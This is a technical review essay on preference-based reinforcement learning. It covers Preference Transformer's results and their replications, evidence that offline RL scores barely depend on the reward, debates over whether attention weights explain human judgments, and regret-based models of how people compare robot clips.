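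AntMaze doesn't fit that explanation. Preference Transformer leads the Markovian network there by 24 points with scripted labels and by 29 with human ones. Since most of the lead appears without any human judgments, a better account of how people choose is probably not the main reason for it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reward based on history gives the agent better guidance. Here too, one dataset has a large effect. Two thirds of the scripted-label gap comes from a medium maze with randomly placed goals, where the Markovian network scored only 4.3.

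On every task, the human labels often differed from the scripted teacher's. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted teacher chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, and the human chose the other. Preference Transformer concludes that results with scripted teachers can be misleading and calls for a new benchmark designed for preference-based reinforcement learning.

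The conclusion is reasonable, but some of the disagreement arose because the instructions for human labellers included a rule about flipped robots that the scripted teacher lacked. A program with the same rule would have matched their labels more often.

The disagreement is also a problem for the study's scores, because Kim and colleagues grade every agent by the true reward, which the scripted teacher also uses. If that reward overlooks things people care about, a high score is not good evidence that the agent does what the labellers wanted. They justify the measure by noting that the labellers were experts who knew the tasks.

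### Later comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, reused the original human labels for locomotion and Robosuite. Their own method fits the agent's estimates of long-term value directly to people's choices, without a reward model. As a baseline, they rebuilt the Markovian network, tuned it carefully and trained it on randomly chosen parts of the clips. Over five runs, this network averaged 87.8 on locomotion, where Kim and colleagues had reported 62.4 for the same type of model and 83.7 for Preference Transformer. On Robosuite it averaged 79.7, against 74.7 for Preference Transformer. The baseline has about 350,000 parameters, compared with 2.9 million for the transformer.

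Hejna and Sadigh copied Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper and gave it no extra tuning. They also note that training on parts of clips doesn't suit a model whose rewards depend on history. So they have not shown that the Markovian network is better. But their result makes it quite possible that the original gap on these two domains came from a poorly tuned baseline.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with new labels. The researchers paid about 100 workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips. They gave the workers written criteria and five worked examples, and discarded labels that did not agree well enough with expert answers on a set of comparisons. They compared a plain Markovian network with a transformer modelled on Preference Transformer, over three runs.

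With Implicit Q-Learning, the Markovian network did slightly better on nine locomotion datasets (73.3 against 69.1), and the two nearly tied on six maze datasets (55.9 against 56.1). The transformer did better on nine robot-hand datasets (54.1 against 49.3), mostly because of one hammering task. Most of the 2023 locomotion gap came from hopper-medium-replay, but here the order was reversed, with the Markovian network scoring 87.1 and the transformer 22.7.

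The transformer did better with the two other offline algorithms that Yuan and colleagues tried, leading by 71.8 to 51.9 on locomotion with TD3BC and by 50.1 to 37.1 in the mazes with CQL. They conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially where the true reward is sparse. That is a fair reading of their results as a whole, but it doesn't hold for locomotion or the mazes with Implicit Q-Learning, the algorithm Kim and colleagues used.

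In 2023, Kim and colleagues found that their Markovian network scored 17 points lower on locomotion with human labels than with scripted ones, and they took this as a sign that scripted teachers don't behave like people. But Yuan and colleagues' Markovian network scored almost the same with crowd labels (73.3) as with scripted labels (73.7). Human labels therefore don't always make the standard model perform much worse.

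Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, retrained Preference Transformer on the original locomotion labels with eight random seeds. It averaged 87.1, close to the 89.5 they got with the true reward, so the re-run confirms the original locomotion score. They did not include a Markovian network.

The next table compares these results for only the eight locomotion and maze datasets from the 2023 study. All the agents learned with Implicit Q-Learning.

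| | Labels | Locomotion: Markovian | Locomotion: transformer | AntMaze: Markovian | AntMaze: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | researchers | 62.4 | 83.7 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, 2023 | same | 87.8 | – | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | crowd workers | 89.5 | 74.9 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Rajaram and colleagues, 2025 | same as 2023 | – | 87.1 | – | – |

The transformer's scores are fairly similar across studies, but the Markovian network's vary widely and are lowest in the 2023 paper. The simplest explanation is that the paper's Markovian baseline was weak. This is less certain for AntMaze, because no study in the table re-ran the Markovian network there on the original labels, and the crowd labels may have been easier to learn from.

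There is also doubt about AntMaze, which Rajaram and colleagues left out of their tests because of what they call a "critical bug" that another group had reported in 2023. The bug may not favour any one reward model, but Preference Transformer had its largest lead on AntMaze.

Papers from 2026 test newer rivals to Preference Transformer. *PrefMoE*, from May 2026, uses crowd labels on six locomotion and two maze datasets to compare its own model with a Markovian network and PrefMMT, which it describes as the current state of the art among sequence models. PAWS, also from 2026, did somewhat better than Preference Transformer on robot-arm tasks, but the preferences came from a program rather than people.

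### Good scores from wrong rewards

All these studies evaluate a learned reward mainly by how well an agent performs after training on it. This test can tell a good reward from a bad one only if an agent trained on a bad reward would perform badly.

Rajaram and colleagues also compared Preference Transformer's reward with the true reward at every recorded step and calculated the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation. It was 0.34 and 0.50 on the two Walker2d datasets, and 0.04 and −0.09 on the two Hopper datasets. Yet on the Hopper dataset with the −0.09 correlation, the agent scored 89.6 with Preference Transformer's reward and 80.8 with the true reward.

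A low correlation doesn't prove that a reward is bad, because a reward that gives credit for progress in advance can differ from the true reward at every step and still lead to the same behaviour. Rajaram and colleagues justify using correlation by arguing that the labellers' instructions closely matched the true reward. Their own method, which rewards behaviour for resembling the clips that people preferred, reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.84 on the same four datasets.

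In another test, whose result is harder to explain away, they reversed 40% of the labels at random. Preference Transformer's reward on one Walker2d dataset then had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, but the agent still scored 93.7, compared with 109.7 when the labels were intact.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen. An offline algorithm can't try anything out, so it has to be cautious about situations the recordings don't cover. In the Hopper and Walker2d simulations, a run ends when the robot falls. The long recordings therefore come from robots that stayed up, and in most of these datasets they also have the higher scores. An agent that stays in familiar situations for as long as possible will stay upright and keep moving, almost regardless of the reward it is trained on.

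To test this, they replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers, or its own negative, which penalises the robot for doing well. On hopper-medium-expert, a dataset that mixes runs by an expert and a partly trained agent, a cautious algorithm called ATAC scored 104.2 with the true reward, 106.4 with zeros and 90.4 with the negative. Implicit Q-Learning is less cautious, but on the corresponding Walker2d dataset its agents stayed up for an average of 989 out of 1,000 steps with zeros and 857 with the negative.

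The effect is weaker on hopper-medium-replay, where the recordings are more varied and there are more ways to stay upright without doing well. ATAC scored 101.5 there with the true reward, 65.7 with a reward of all zeros, and 48.1 with the negative of the true reward. Implicit Q-Learning scored 61.0, 16.5 and 3.5 with the same three rewards. Its drop is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues had removed the recorded falls before training on the wrong rewards. With the falls removed, it scored only 6.1 even with the true reward.

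*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports a similar check with an algorithm called AWR. On hopper-medium-replay, agents earned an average total of 1,046 with the true reward and 1,127 when every step had the same reward. On hopper-medium-expert, the totals were 623 and 616. With zero reward everywhere, AWR just imitates the recordings, so it gained little or nothing from the true reward on either dataset. A stronger algorithm might benefit from the true reward, as ATAC did on hopper-medium-replay.

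Together, the two studies cover all four of Kim and colleagues' locomotion datasets. The two medium-expert datasets are poor tests of a learned reward, and on the Walker2d one all three of the 2023 reward models scored between 108 and 111. The reward matters more on hopper-medium-replay, so the large gap there could be informative, but the order reversed on that dataset in 2024.

Neither study tested AntMaze or Robosuite. Shin and colleagues found that the reward matters most when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks. In one of their mazes, where the recordings showed a ball travelling between random points, agents scored 134.6 with the true reward and between 30 and 35 with a constant or zero reward. AntMaze is similar, and its scores evidently depend on the reward, since agents trained with the LSTM's reward scored 0 on one of the large-maze datasets in the 2023 study.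 The Robosuite recordings come from people steering the arm through the task, so an agent could probably do fairly well by imitating them.

Researchers knew of the problem before 2023. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of Shin and colleagues' work, looked for tasks on which a constant reward fails. Kim and colleagues cite it as a model for their own set-up but do not compare their results with a constant reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, to show how much of a score the data alone would have produced.

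Shin and colleagues' small user study is an example of a more informative test. Six people compared clips from the ball maze, and the best version of the method scored 122.6 with the reward it learned from their comparisons. Agents with an uninformative reward scored at most 35 in that maze, so most of the 122.6 must have come from what the method learned from those people.

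## Do the learned weights show what people pay attention to?

Kim and colleagues never gave the importance weights to an agent, so we can learn little about the weights from the benchmark scores. They present the weights as a record of which moments in a clip were critical to the viewer's decision. If they are right, researchers could use the weights to find which second of a video a judgement depended on, even with no robot to train.

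"Attention" can mean three things here. In a transformer, it is a set of positive weights that add up to one, which the network uses to average other numbers. In a person comparing clips, it can mean how much a moment influenced their judgment, or where they looked. These can differ, since a viewer may stare at an odd leg movement and then ignore it when judging, or barely glimpse a fall and decide on that alone. Preference Transformer learns only from people's judgments, which contain no information about where they looked, so its weights could at best track influence.

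### Spikes in two maze clips

The published evidence linking the learned weights to what people pay attention to is mainly a plot of two clips from a large maze. In one, the weight spikes as the robot turns right towards the goal. In the other, the robot struggles in a corner, and the weight spikes when it flips over. Kim and colleagues also made videos in which the border of the frame brightens as the weight rises, and judged from these that the weights match human intent.

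The flip is the better example because the written instructions told labellers to mark down a robot that had fallen. This gives us a reason, independent of the model, to think the flip affected the verdict. But these are only two clips, selected from a task with 1,000 comparisons. A program could find every flip in the compared clips and check whether the average weight is higher during flips than elsewhere, but Kim and colleagues don't report such a check.

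### The peak-end rule

The idea that a few moments dominate a judgement comes from research on memory. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) summarises the peak-end rule, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced. According to this rule, people remember how good or bad an episode was as roughly a weighted average of its most intense moment and its final part. As a result, the episode's length often makes little difference to how people rate it afterwards, an effect called duration neglect.

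An experiment by Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), shows both effects. In one trial, each of 32 students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

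The standard preference model has trouble explaining this result. Suppose each second at 14°C has a reward of −10, which then rises steadily to −6 over the extra half-minute. The partial returns are −600 for the short trial and −840 for the long one, so the model predicts that people will choose the short trial. A peak-end score that weights the worst and last moments equally is −10 for the short trial and −8 for the long one, which favours the long trial.

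A plain average also favours the long trial, at −9.3 compared with −10 for the short one. The cold-water choice is therefore evidence against adding up the rewards, but it does not show that people give extra weight to peaks and endings. Preference Transformer could reproduce the choice with equal weights, because its weights always add up to one and equal weights would therefore give a plain average. Its experiments could not show duration neglect, since every clip had the same length. They could have tested for an effect of endings by averaging the weight at each position over all the clips.

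It is also uncertain how far the peak-end rule applies to people watching robots. The students were remembering their own pain, whereas someone comparing clips judges another's performance, often with the clips still on the screen. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, write that if people watch two clips one after the other, the order may affect their choice, and they may remember the later parts of each clip better. The researchers therefore showed short clips side by side on an endless loop, with no time limit, so that people could review every part many times. They hoped that this would partly reduce the peak-end effect.

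If they are right, a moment's influence depends on the interface as well as the person, so weights learned from clips that people saw once might be wrong for the same people watching looped clips. Bewley and Lecue add that a viewer may react to something that nearly happened, such as a collision the robot narrowly avoided. The model can put a high weight on the near miss but not on the collision, because the collision is not a step in the clip.

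Even if the learned weights matched people's judgements perfectly, they might not belong in a reward. Mitsokapas and Harris analyse a mathematical model of an agent that chooses between two options and remembers only the best outcome it has had from each. Depending on how random its choices are, a lucky early experience can trap it permanently in the option that is worse on average. An engineer who finds that viewers judge by peaks still has to decide whether the peaks are what viewers care about or a distortion to correct.

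### What a high weight means inside the model

Before asking whether the weights match a person, one can ask what they reveal about the network. A step's effect on the score depends on its reward as well as its weight. Let S be the score of a clip. If step t is removed, the other rewards stay fixed and the remaining weights are scaled up to add to one again, the change in the score is

$$S - S_{\text{without } t} = \frac{w_t\,(\hat{r}_t - S)}{1 - w_t}$$

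In the earlier example of a robot that walks, stumbles and walks on, the stumble had a weight of 0.6 and a reward of −2, and the score was −0.8. The formula gives 0.6 × (−1.2)/0.4 = −1.8, so the stumble lowers the score from 1 to −0.8. If the stumble's reward had equalled the score, its weight of 0.6 would not have affected the score. In a stretch where every step is equally good, the model can distribute the weights in any way without changing its prediction, so a spike there would mean nothing.

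Multiplying each weight by its reward does not solve the problem, because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Adding 2 to every reward in the example changes the rewards from 1, −2 and 1 to 3, 0 and 3. Since the weights add up to one, every clip's score also rises by 2 and the predicted choices stay the same. But the product for the stumble goes from −1.2 to 0, which wrongly suggests that the stumble no longer matters. The difference between the reward and the score in the formula doesn't change, because both rise by 2.

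The weights are also not unique. In the earlier two-step example, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gave the same score as equal weights with different rewards. The unequal weights suggest that the viewer cared almost entirely about the second step, while the equal weights suggest that both steps counted the same. Kim and colleagues trained eight reward models on each set of answers, so they could have checked whether the weights spiked in the same places in all eight.

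### Is attention an explanation?

Language researchers have debated the same question. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM produces a vector for each word of the review, an attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a probability. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to giving each word a score, taking a weighted average of the scores and applying the logistic function. Preference Transformer scores a clip in nearly the same way, with steps in place of words, so the debate applies to it quite directly.

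Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the words with high weights should affect the output most. They compared each word's weight with how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and with how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was about 0.1 when the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts.

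Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. One negative review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and the network put the most weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that moved the attention to "was" and gave the same output, a 1% probability that the review was positive. Anyone shown the second set would draw a different conclusion about why the network classified the review as negative.

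In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that a network's weights are not free to vary in this way, because the network learned them together with its other parameters. Swapping in new weights for one review at a time does not produce a working model that would generate those weights itself. They also argue that the weights can be an explanation without being the only one, since the trained network used them even though other weights could have led to the same output.

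They proposed tests of whether attention can explain a network's predictions. The simplest is to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the network. On two news datasets this barely reduced accuracy (on one, from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect), and they concluded that attention can't explain much where the network doesn't need it. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did help on that task.

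Another test moves the weights into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights identify important words, they should help there too. On the diabetes records, the simple network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.753 with weights from the LSTM. It scored only 0.503 with weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to differ as much as possible from the LSTM's while keeping the same predictions. But on anaemia records, the deliberately different weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

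Both sides have a point about Preference Transformer. The trained model uses its learned weights to compute a score, so the weights are an explanation of that score in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense. But the 2023 experiments did not include a version with all weights fixed at the same value, so the results don't show whether the model needs learned weights to predict people's choices.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This is probably because an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, so a high weight on one word may be due to another. Preference Transformer's first layer similarly lets the vector for each step draw on every earlier step. A high weight two seconds into a clip might therefore depend on something that happened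 one second in.

Even if the weights show what the network relies on, people may have judged the clips for different reasons. If a robot nearly always wobbles before it falls, a model can predict people's choices equally well by putting the weight on the wobble or on the fall, even if viewers only minded the fall. Each comparison records a single choice between two whole clips, which is not enough to distinguish the effects of events that nearly always occur together.

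### Attention from a model of the world

Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR instead takes its weights from a transformer trained to predict the simulated robot's next state from its past states and actions. This world model is trained on the robot's recorded experience, without any human preferences. Verma and Metcalf assume that the states most useful for predicting the future also summarise what happened in a clip, and that these are the states people notice when they judge it.

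For each clip that a person has compared, the method feeds the clip's states and actions into the world model. It takes the attention weights that the world model uses in its last prediction and averages them over the layers, which gives each step an importance α. The reward model is an ordinary network that looks at one step at a time. Its rewards for the clip add up to a predicted return G, and Hindsight PRIOR redistributes this total in proportion to importance. The target for step t is α_t × G. An auxiliary loss then penalises the distance between the rewards and their targets:

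$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\hat{r}_t - \alpha_t\, G\right)^2$$

Here T is the number of steps in the clip, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. If a three-step clip has rewards of 1, 1 and 4 and importances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, then G is 6 and the targets are 1.2, 3.6 and 1.2. The total stays the same, but the penalty moves much of the reward from the last step to the middle one.

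Verma and Metcalf point out that importance is not the same as value, so they use the weights only to divide up a return. Their formula still links the two, because the importances are never negative and every target therefore has the same sign as G. Suppose a clip has rewards of 2 for walking, −1 for a stumble and 2 for walking on, with the same importances as before. G is 3, so the target for the stumble is 1.8, the highest in the clip. The auxiliary loss therefore pushes up the reward for the stumble, and the preference loss has to counteract it.

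Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). The agents practised in the simulator while the reward model was learning, unlike those in the offline experiments with Preference Transformer. Performance was measured throughout training, as a fraction of what an agent with the true reward achieved. Verma and Metcalf report average gains of 20% on MetaWorld and 15% on DMC. These figures match Hindsight PRIOR's lead over the average of four rival methods, with scores of 0.66 against 0.55 on MetaWorld and 0.59 against 0.51 on DMC. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR did better with 20% of the answers wrong than PEBBLE, the method it builds on, did with none wrong.

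The weights seem to have contributed to this. When Verma and Metcalf gave every step the same importance, the method performed only about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better. When they made λ so large that the preferences hardly counted, the agent learned nothing, as one would expect, since a reward of zero everywhere makes the auxiliary loss zero.

But none of this is evidence that the world model attends to what people attend to. In all the experiments, a program answered the comparisons by adding up the true reward, with every step weighted equally, so there was no human attention for the weights to match. Hindsight PRIOR must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because it gave the reward model a sensible way to choose among the many rewards that fit a few answers.

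Verma and Metcalf looked at some of the weights directly. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, when the character jumps from a platform to a rope, the world model attends to the point of take-off. They found this reasonable, but acknowledged that people may differ and that the method assumes the states that matter to the world model also matter to "an arbitrary human". They left the comparison with human attention to future work.

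### Sharing out a language model's score

Attention can serve the same purpose in language models. As *RED* (2024) explains, a language model in standard RLHF chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished reply. Apart from a small penalty for diverging from the original model, every token except the last has a reward of zero. The learning algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens made the reply good or bad.

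*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens of a reply. The method averages the last layer's weights over the attention heads and gives each token a share in proportion to its weight. A four-token reply with a score of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 would get token rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

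The paper treats attention as a guide to which tokens the score depends on, an assumption that Jain and Wallace dispute. A mistake is less serious here than it would be in a claim about people. As long as the shares add up to the original score and later rewards are not discounted, each complete reply keeps the same total. Poor weights can then slow learning or make it less stable, but they don't change which reply is best.

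### Measuring attention more directly

To find out which moments influence people, researchers need more data than the choice between two clips. They could cut a stumble out of a clip, ask people to compare the clips again, and see whether their choice changes. That would measure influence directly, and researchers could compare the result with the model's prediction for the edited clip. They could also track where people look while comparing clips. The study that Kim and colleagues cite tracked where people looked while playing games. Long looks would still reflect interest or confusion as well as influence.

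People can also mark the moment themselves. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Participants could stop the arm at any time and show it a better movement. The timing of an interruption gives information that a judgment of a whole clip lacks.

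Wang and Fitzgerald compared two accounts of how a person's opinion of a robot's behaviour changes before they intervene. In the first, it falls steadily until the intervention. In the second, inspired by the peak-end rule, it rises to a peak and then drops. The researchers trained a model on each account and used it to predict when the person would intervene. With the best-performing time window, the average error was 0.94 seconds for the steady-decline model and 1.11 seconds for the peak-and-drop model. The steady-decline model was also better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go.

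This suggests that an interruption often follows a gradual build-up, so the moment when someone reaches for the controls may not be the moment that bothered them. The result is only weak evidence against the peak-end rule, because that rule describes how people remember an episode once it is over, and the people in Wang and Fitzgerald's data were reacting while the robot moved. Also, the "peak" in the model is the best point before things got worse, whereas Kahneman's is the most intense moment, good or bad.

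People can also state their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving around obstacles. People ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal features. Nayak and colleagues then trained driving policies on a mixture of the learned reward and an ordinary task reward. Three annotators compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

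The annotators preferred the policy's drives more often when its reward model had learned from reasons as well as choices. The share rose from 33% to 65% with the learned reward at the lower of two strengths, and from 23% to 67% at the higher. But a simple penalty on rewards that were very large or changed sharply from one step to the next did at least as well without any reasons, reaching 68% at the lower strength and 82% at the higher. Using both the reasons and the penalty gave 67% and 80%.

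The tags describe a quality of the whole drive and don't mark when it mattered. Nayak and colleagues' network also averages its features equally over all the steps before it predicts the reasons, so it has no importance weights to compare with the tags. Their result still raises a doubt about looking for critical moments in the reward itself. The penalty discourages sudden spikes in the reward, and the annotators liked the policies trained with this penalty at least as much as those trained with people's stated reasons.

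## Do people judge a clip by its rewards or by its decisions?

The standard preference model and Preference Transformer weight a clip's moments differently, but both score the clip by the rewards inside it. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge the decisions in a clip, and usually prefer the clip with less regret. In an experiment with human viewers, regret predicted choices better than partial return did, though neither predicted them closely.

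### Value and regret

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the best action, Q equals V. For a worse action Q is lower, and the difference V − Q is the regret of that step. The same difference with its sign reversed, Q − V, is the action's advantage. Knox and colleagues add up the regret over the H steps of a clip and put the totals into the usual logistic function:

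$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[ V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t) \right], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

The formula becomes simpler in a deterministic task, where every action has only one possible result. Q is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, so the regret of a step is V(s_t) − r_t − V(s_{t+1}). In the sum over the clip, the value of each state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. These terms cancel, which leaves

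$$\text{regret}(A) = V(\text{start}) - R(A) - V(\text{end})$$

where R(A) is the partial return. The regret model therefore adds two things to the standard one: how good the situation was at the start of the clip, and how good it is at the end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. In two clips of two moves each, the agent loses 2 points, but it heads for the goal in one and away from it in the other. In their second example, one car speeds towards a brick wall and is about to crash when the clip ends, while another starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The table shows the numbers for both examples, using made-up values for the cars and a starting point five moves from the goal.

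| | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two moves away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

In the first example, the standard model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret model predicts that a viewer will pick the agent heading for the goal with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or about 0.98. In the second example, the standard model predicts that viewers will prefer the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the car with the scrape.

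The scraped car's start value is only −1, even though the car is about to hit a wall, because V assumes perfect driving from that point on, and a perfect driver would only scrape the car. Knox and colleagues write that this clip wins because the car's situation improves greatly. By their own definition, however, the value rises by only 1 point, the penalty for the scrape. The clip wins because the other driver's decisions lost 100 points. A viewer who considers the first driver's position desperate is using a different idea of value, perhaps one based on what an ordinary driver would manage.

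The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful where they lack expertise. It also assumes that people value a good decision over a lucky result. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was a poor decision because tickets lose money on average, so its regret is positive.

### The delivery experiment

To test the model, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. They lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some squares held a coin worth 1 point or a roadblock that took away 1 point.

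The researchers presented these points as dollars and told people to maximise the van's profit. People practised on several small maps and then drove twice on the map used in the study. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that viewers know the best decision.

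Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the rules. They excluded another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

Because the researchers had set the reward themselves, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. They fitted only a scale factor for the reward, then measured how well each quantity predicted choices left out of the fit. The cross-entropy loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

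These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56 for the choices people actually made. The regret model is better but leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because people could also answer "same", and each such answer adds at least 0.69 to the total under any of these models. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes the comparison more informative, but the gap might be smaller for pairs drawn at random.

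The researchers also tested whether the start and end of a clip affect people's choices apart from its partial return. They grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return, either 1 or 2 points, so that this difference could not explain why choices varied within a group. In each group, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's situation improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

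Knox and colleagues also fitted the weights of the three terms to the data. In the regret model, all three have the same weight. In the fitted model, the end value had 94% of the weight of partial return, but the start value had only 53%. The loss fell to 0.55. So people's choices depended strongly on where the van ended up, but people made less allowance for how good or bad its starting position was than the regret model assumes.

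### Learning to drive from the choices

The researchers next hid the true reward and tried to recover it from the choices with each preference model. They calculated the best driving policy for each learned reward and scored that policy by the true reward. A score of 0 is random driving, 1 is the best possible, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

With all 1,812 choices, both models led to near-optimal driving. The same was true of every subset down to about 180 choices, although the regret model's average score was almost always slightly higher. With about 90 choices or fewer, the regret model reached the near-optimal level more often. Its lead was statistically significant with about 90 and about 36 choices, but not with 18. On this task, the main benefit of using the better model of people was therefore needing less data.

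The partial-return model did this well only after a second round of data collection. After the first round, of 1,437 choices, its learned reward led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. In that round, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves. Adding a constant to the reward for every move therefore doesn't change the partial-return model's predictions, but it can change whether the van hurries to its destination or drives around forever. Knox and colleagues added clips in which the run ended early to the second round for this reason. When they removed only those clips, the score fell back to −12.7.

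This failure is dramatic, but it is little evidence of how people choose, because it can also happen when a program chooses strictly by partial return. It concerns what can be learned from the choices, a question on which Knox and colleagues also prove theorems that favour regret.

In simulations on 100 random grids, the researchers tried mismatched pairs, in which a program chose by one model and the learner assumed the other. A learner that assumed partial return did better with choices based on regret than a learner that assumed regret did with choices based on partial return. The researchers do not find this worrying, since people do not seem to choose by partial return. But the fitted weights suggest that people do not quite choose by regret either, so the regret model's lower tolerance for a mismatch is a real disadvantage.

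### What a taught reward can show

If a viewer makes a surprising choice between two walking robots, they may value something unexpected, or they may turn their values into choices in an unexpected way. Most studies of preferences have trouble telling which. In the delivery task, the researchers taught everyone the reward and gave them the same goal, so they could separately study how people turn values into choices.

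One drawback is that the participants did not choose the goal themselves. They had just practised driving to a destination for profit, which probably encouraged them to think about the rest of the route. Someone comparing two clips of a robot walking with no set destination may think less about what comes next. The grid was also small enough for a computer to calculate the value of every square exactly, which is not possible for most robot tasks, let alone conversations.

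The experiment also cannot fully answer whether people judge decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from what they call the change in expected return:

$$\Delta(A) = R(A) + V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start})$$

An outcome model scores a clip by how much better or worse off the agent is afterwards, including the effects of luck. In a deterministic task, this score is the regret with its sign reversed, so the outcome model and the regret model make the same predictions. The 2022 data came from a delivery-van task in which every move had a certain result. They show that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but they fit a viewer who judges outcomes as well as one who judges decisions.

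Judging a clip by its rewards and judging it by its decisions can give different answers when outcomes depend on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a map where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it. If the van takes a bad gamble on a tunnel and comes out close to its destination, the change in expected return is high. Under the regret model, the gamble is still a mistake. Knox and colleagues had already suspected in 2022 that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

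### When a program mistakes regret for reward

Most systems still assume that people choose by partial return. In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues worked out what such a system learns if people choose by regret instead. The per-step numbers that best explain people's choices are then advantages, which are 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The network therefore learns advantages, which the engineers mistake for a reward function.

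The mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. In every state, the best action has a reward of 0 and no action has a higher one, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking a best action. These actions are also best under the true reward. Learning can even be easier, because the agent can identify the best action from the immediate reward without looking ahead. In the researchers' simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

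An agent can learn the wrong behavior when the best action in some state gets a number other than 0. This easily happens because the standard fit leaves the zero point arbitrary. In the task that deducts 1 point per move, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2, since it wastes one move and requires another to undo it. If the network's numbers are all 1.5 too high, a move towards the goal gains 1.5 points and a move away loses only 0.5. The agent can then gain 1 point per round trip by pacing back and forth, so it has no reason to reach the goal. If the numbers are too low, the agent may end a run early when it should keep going.

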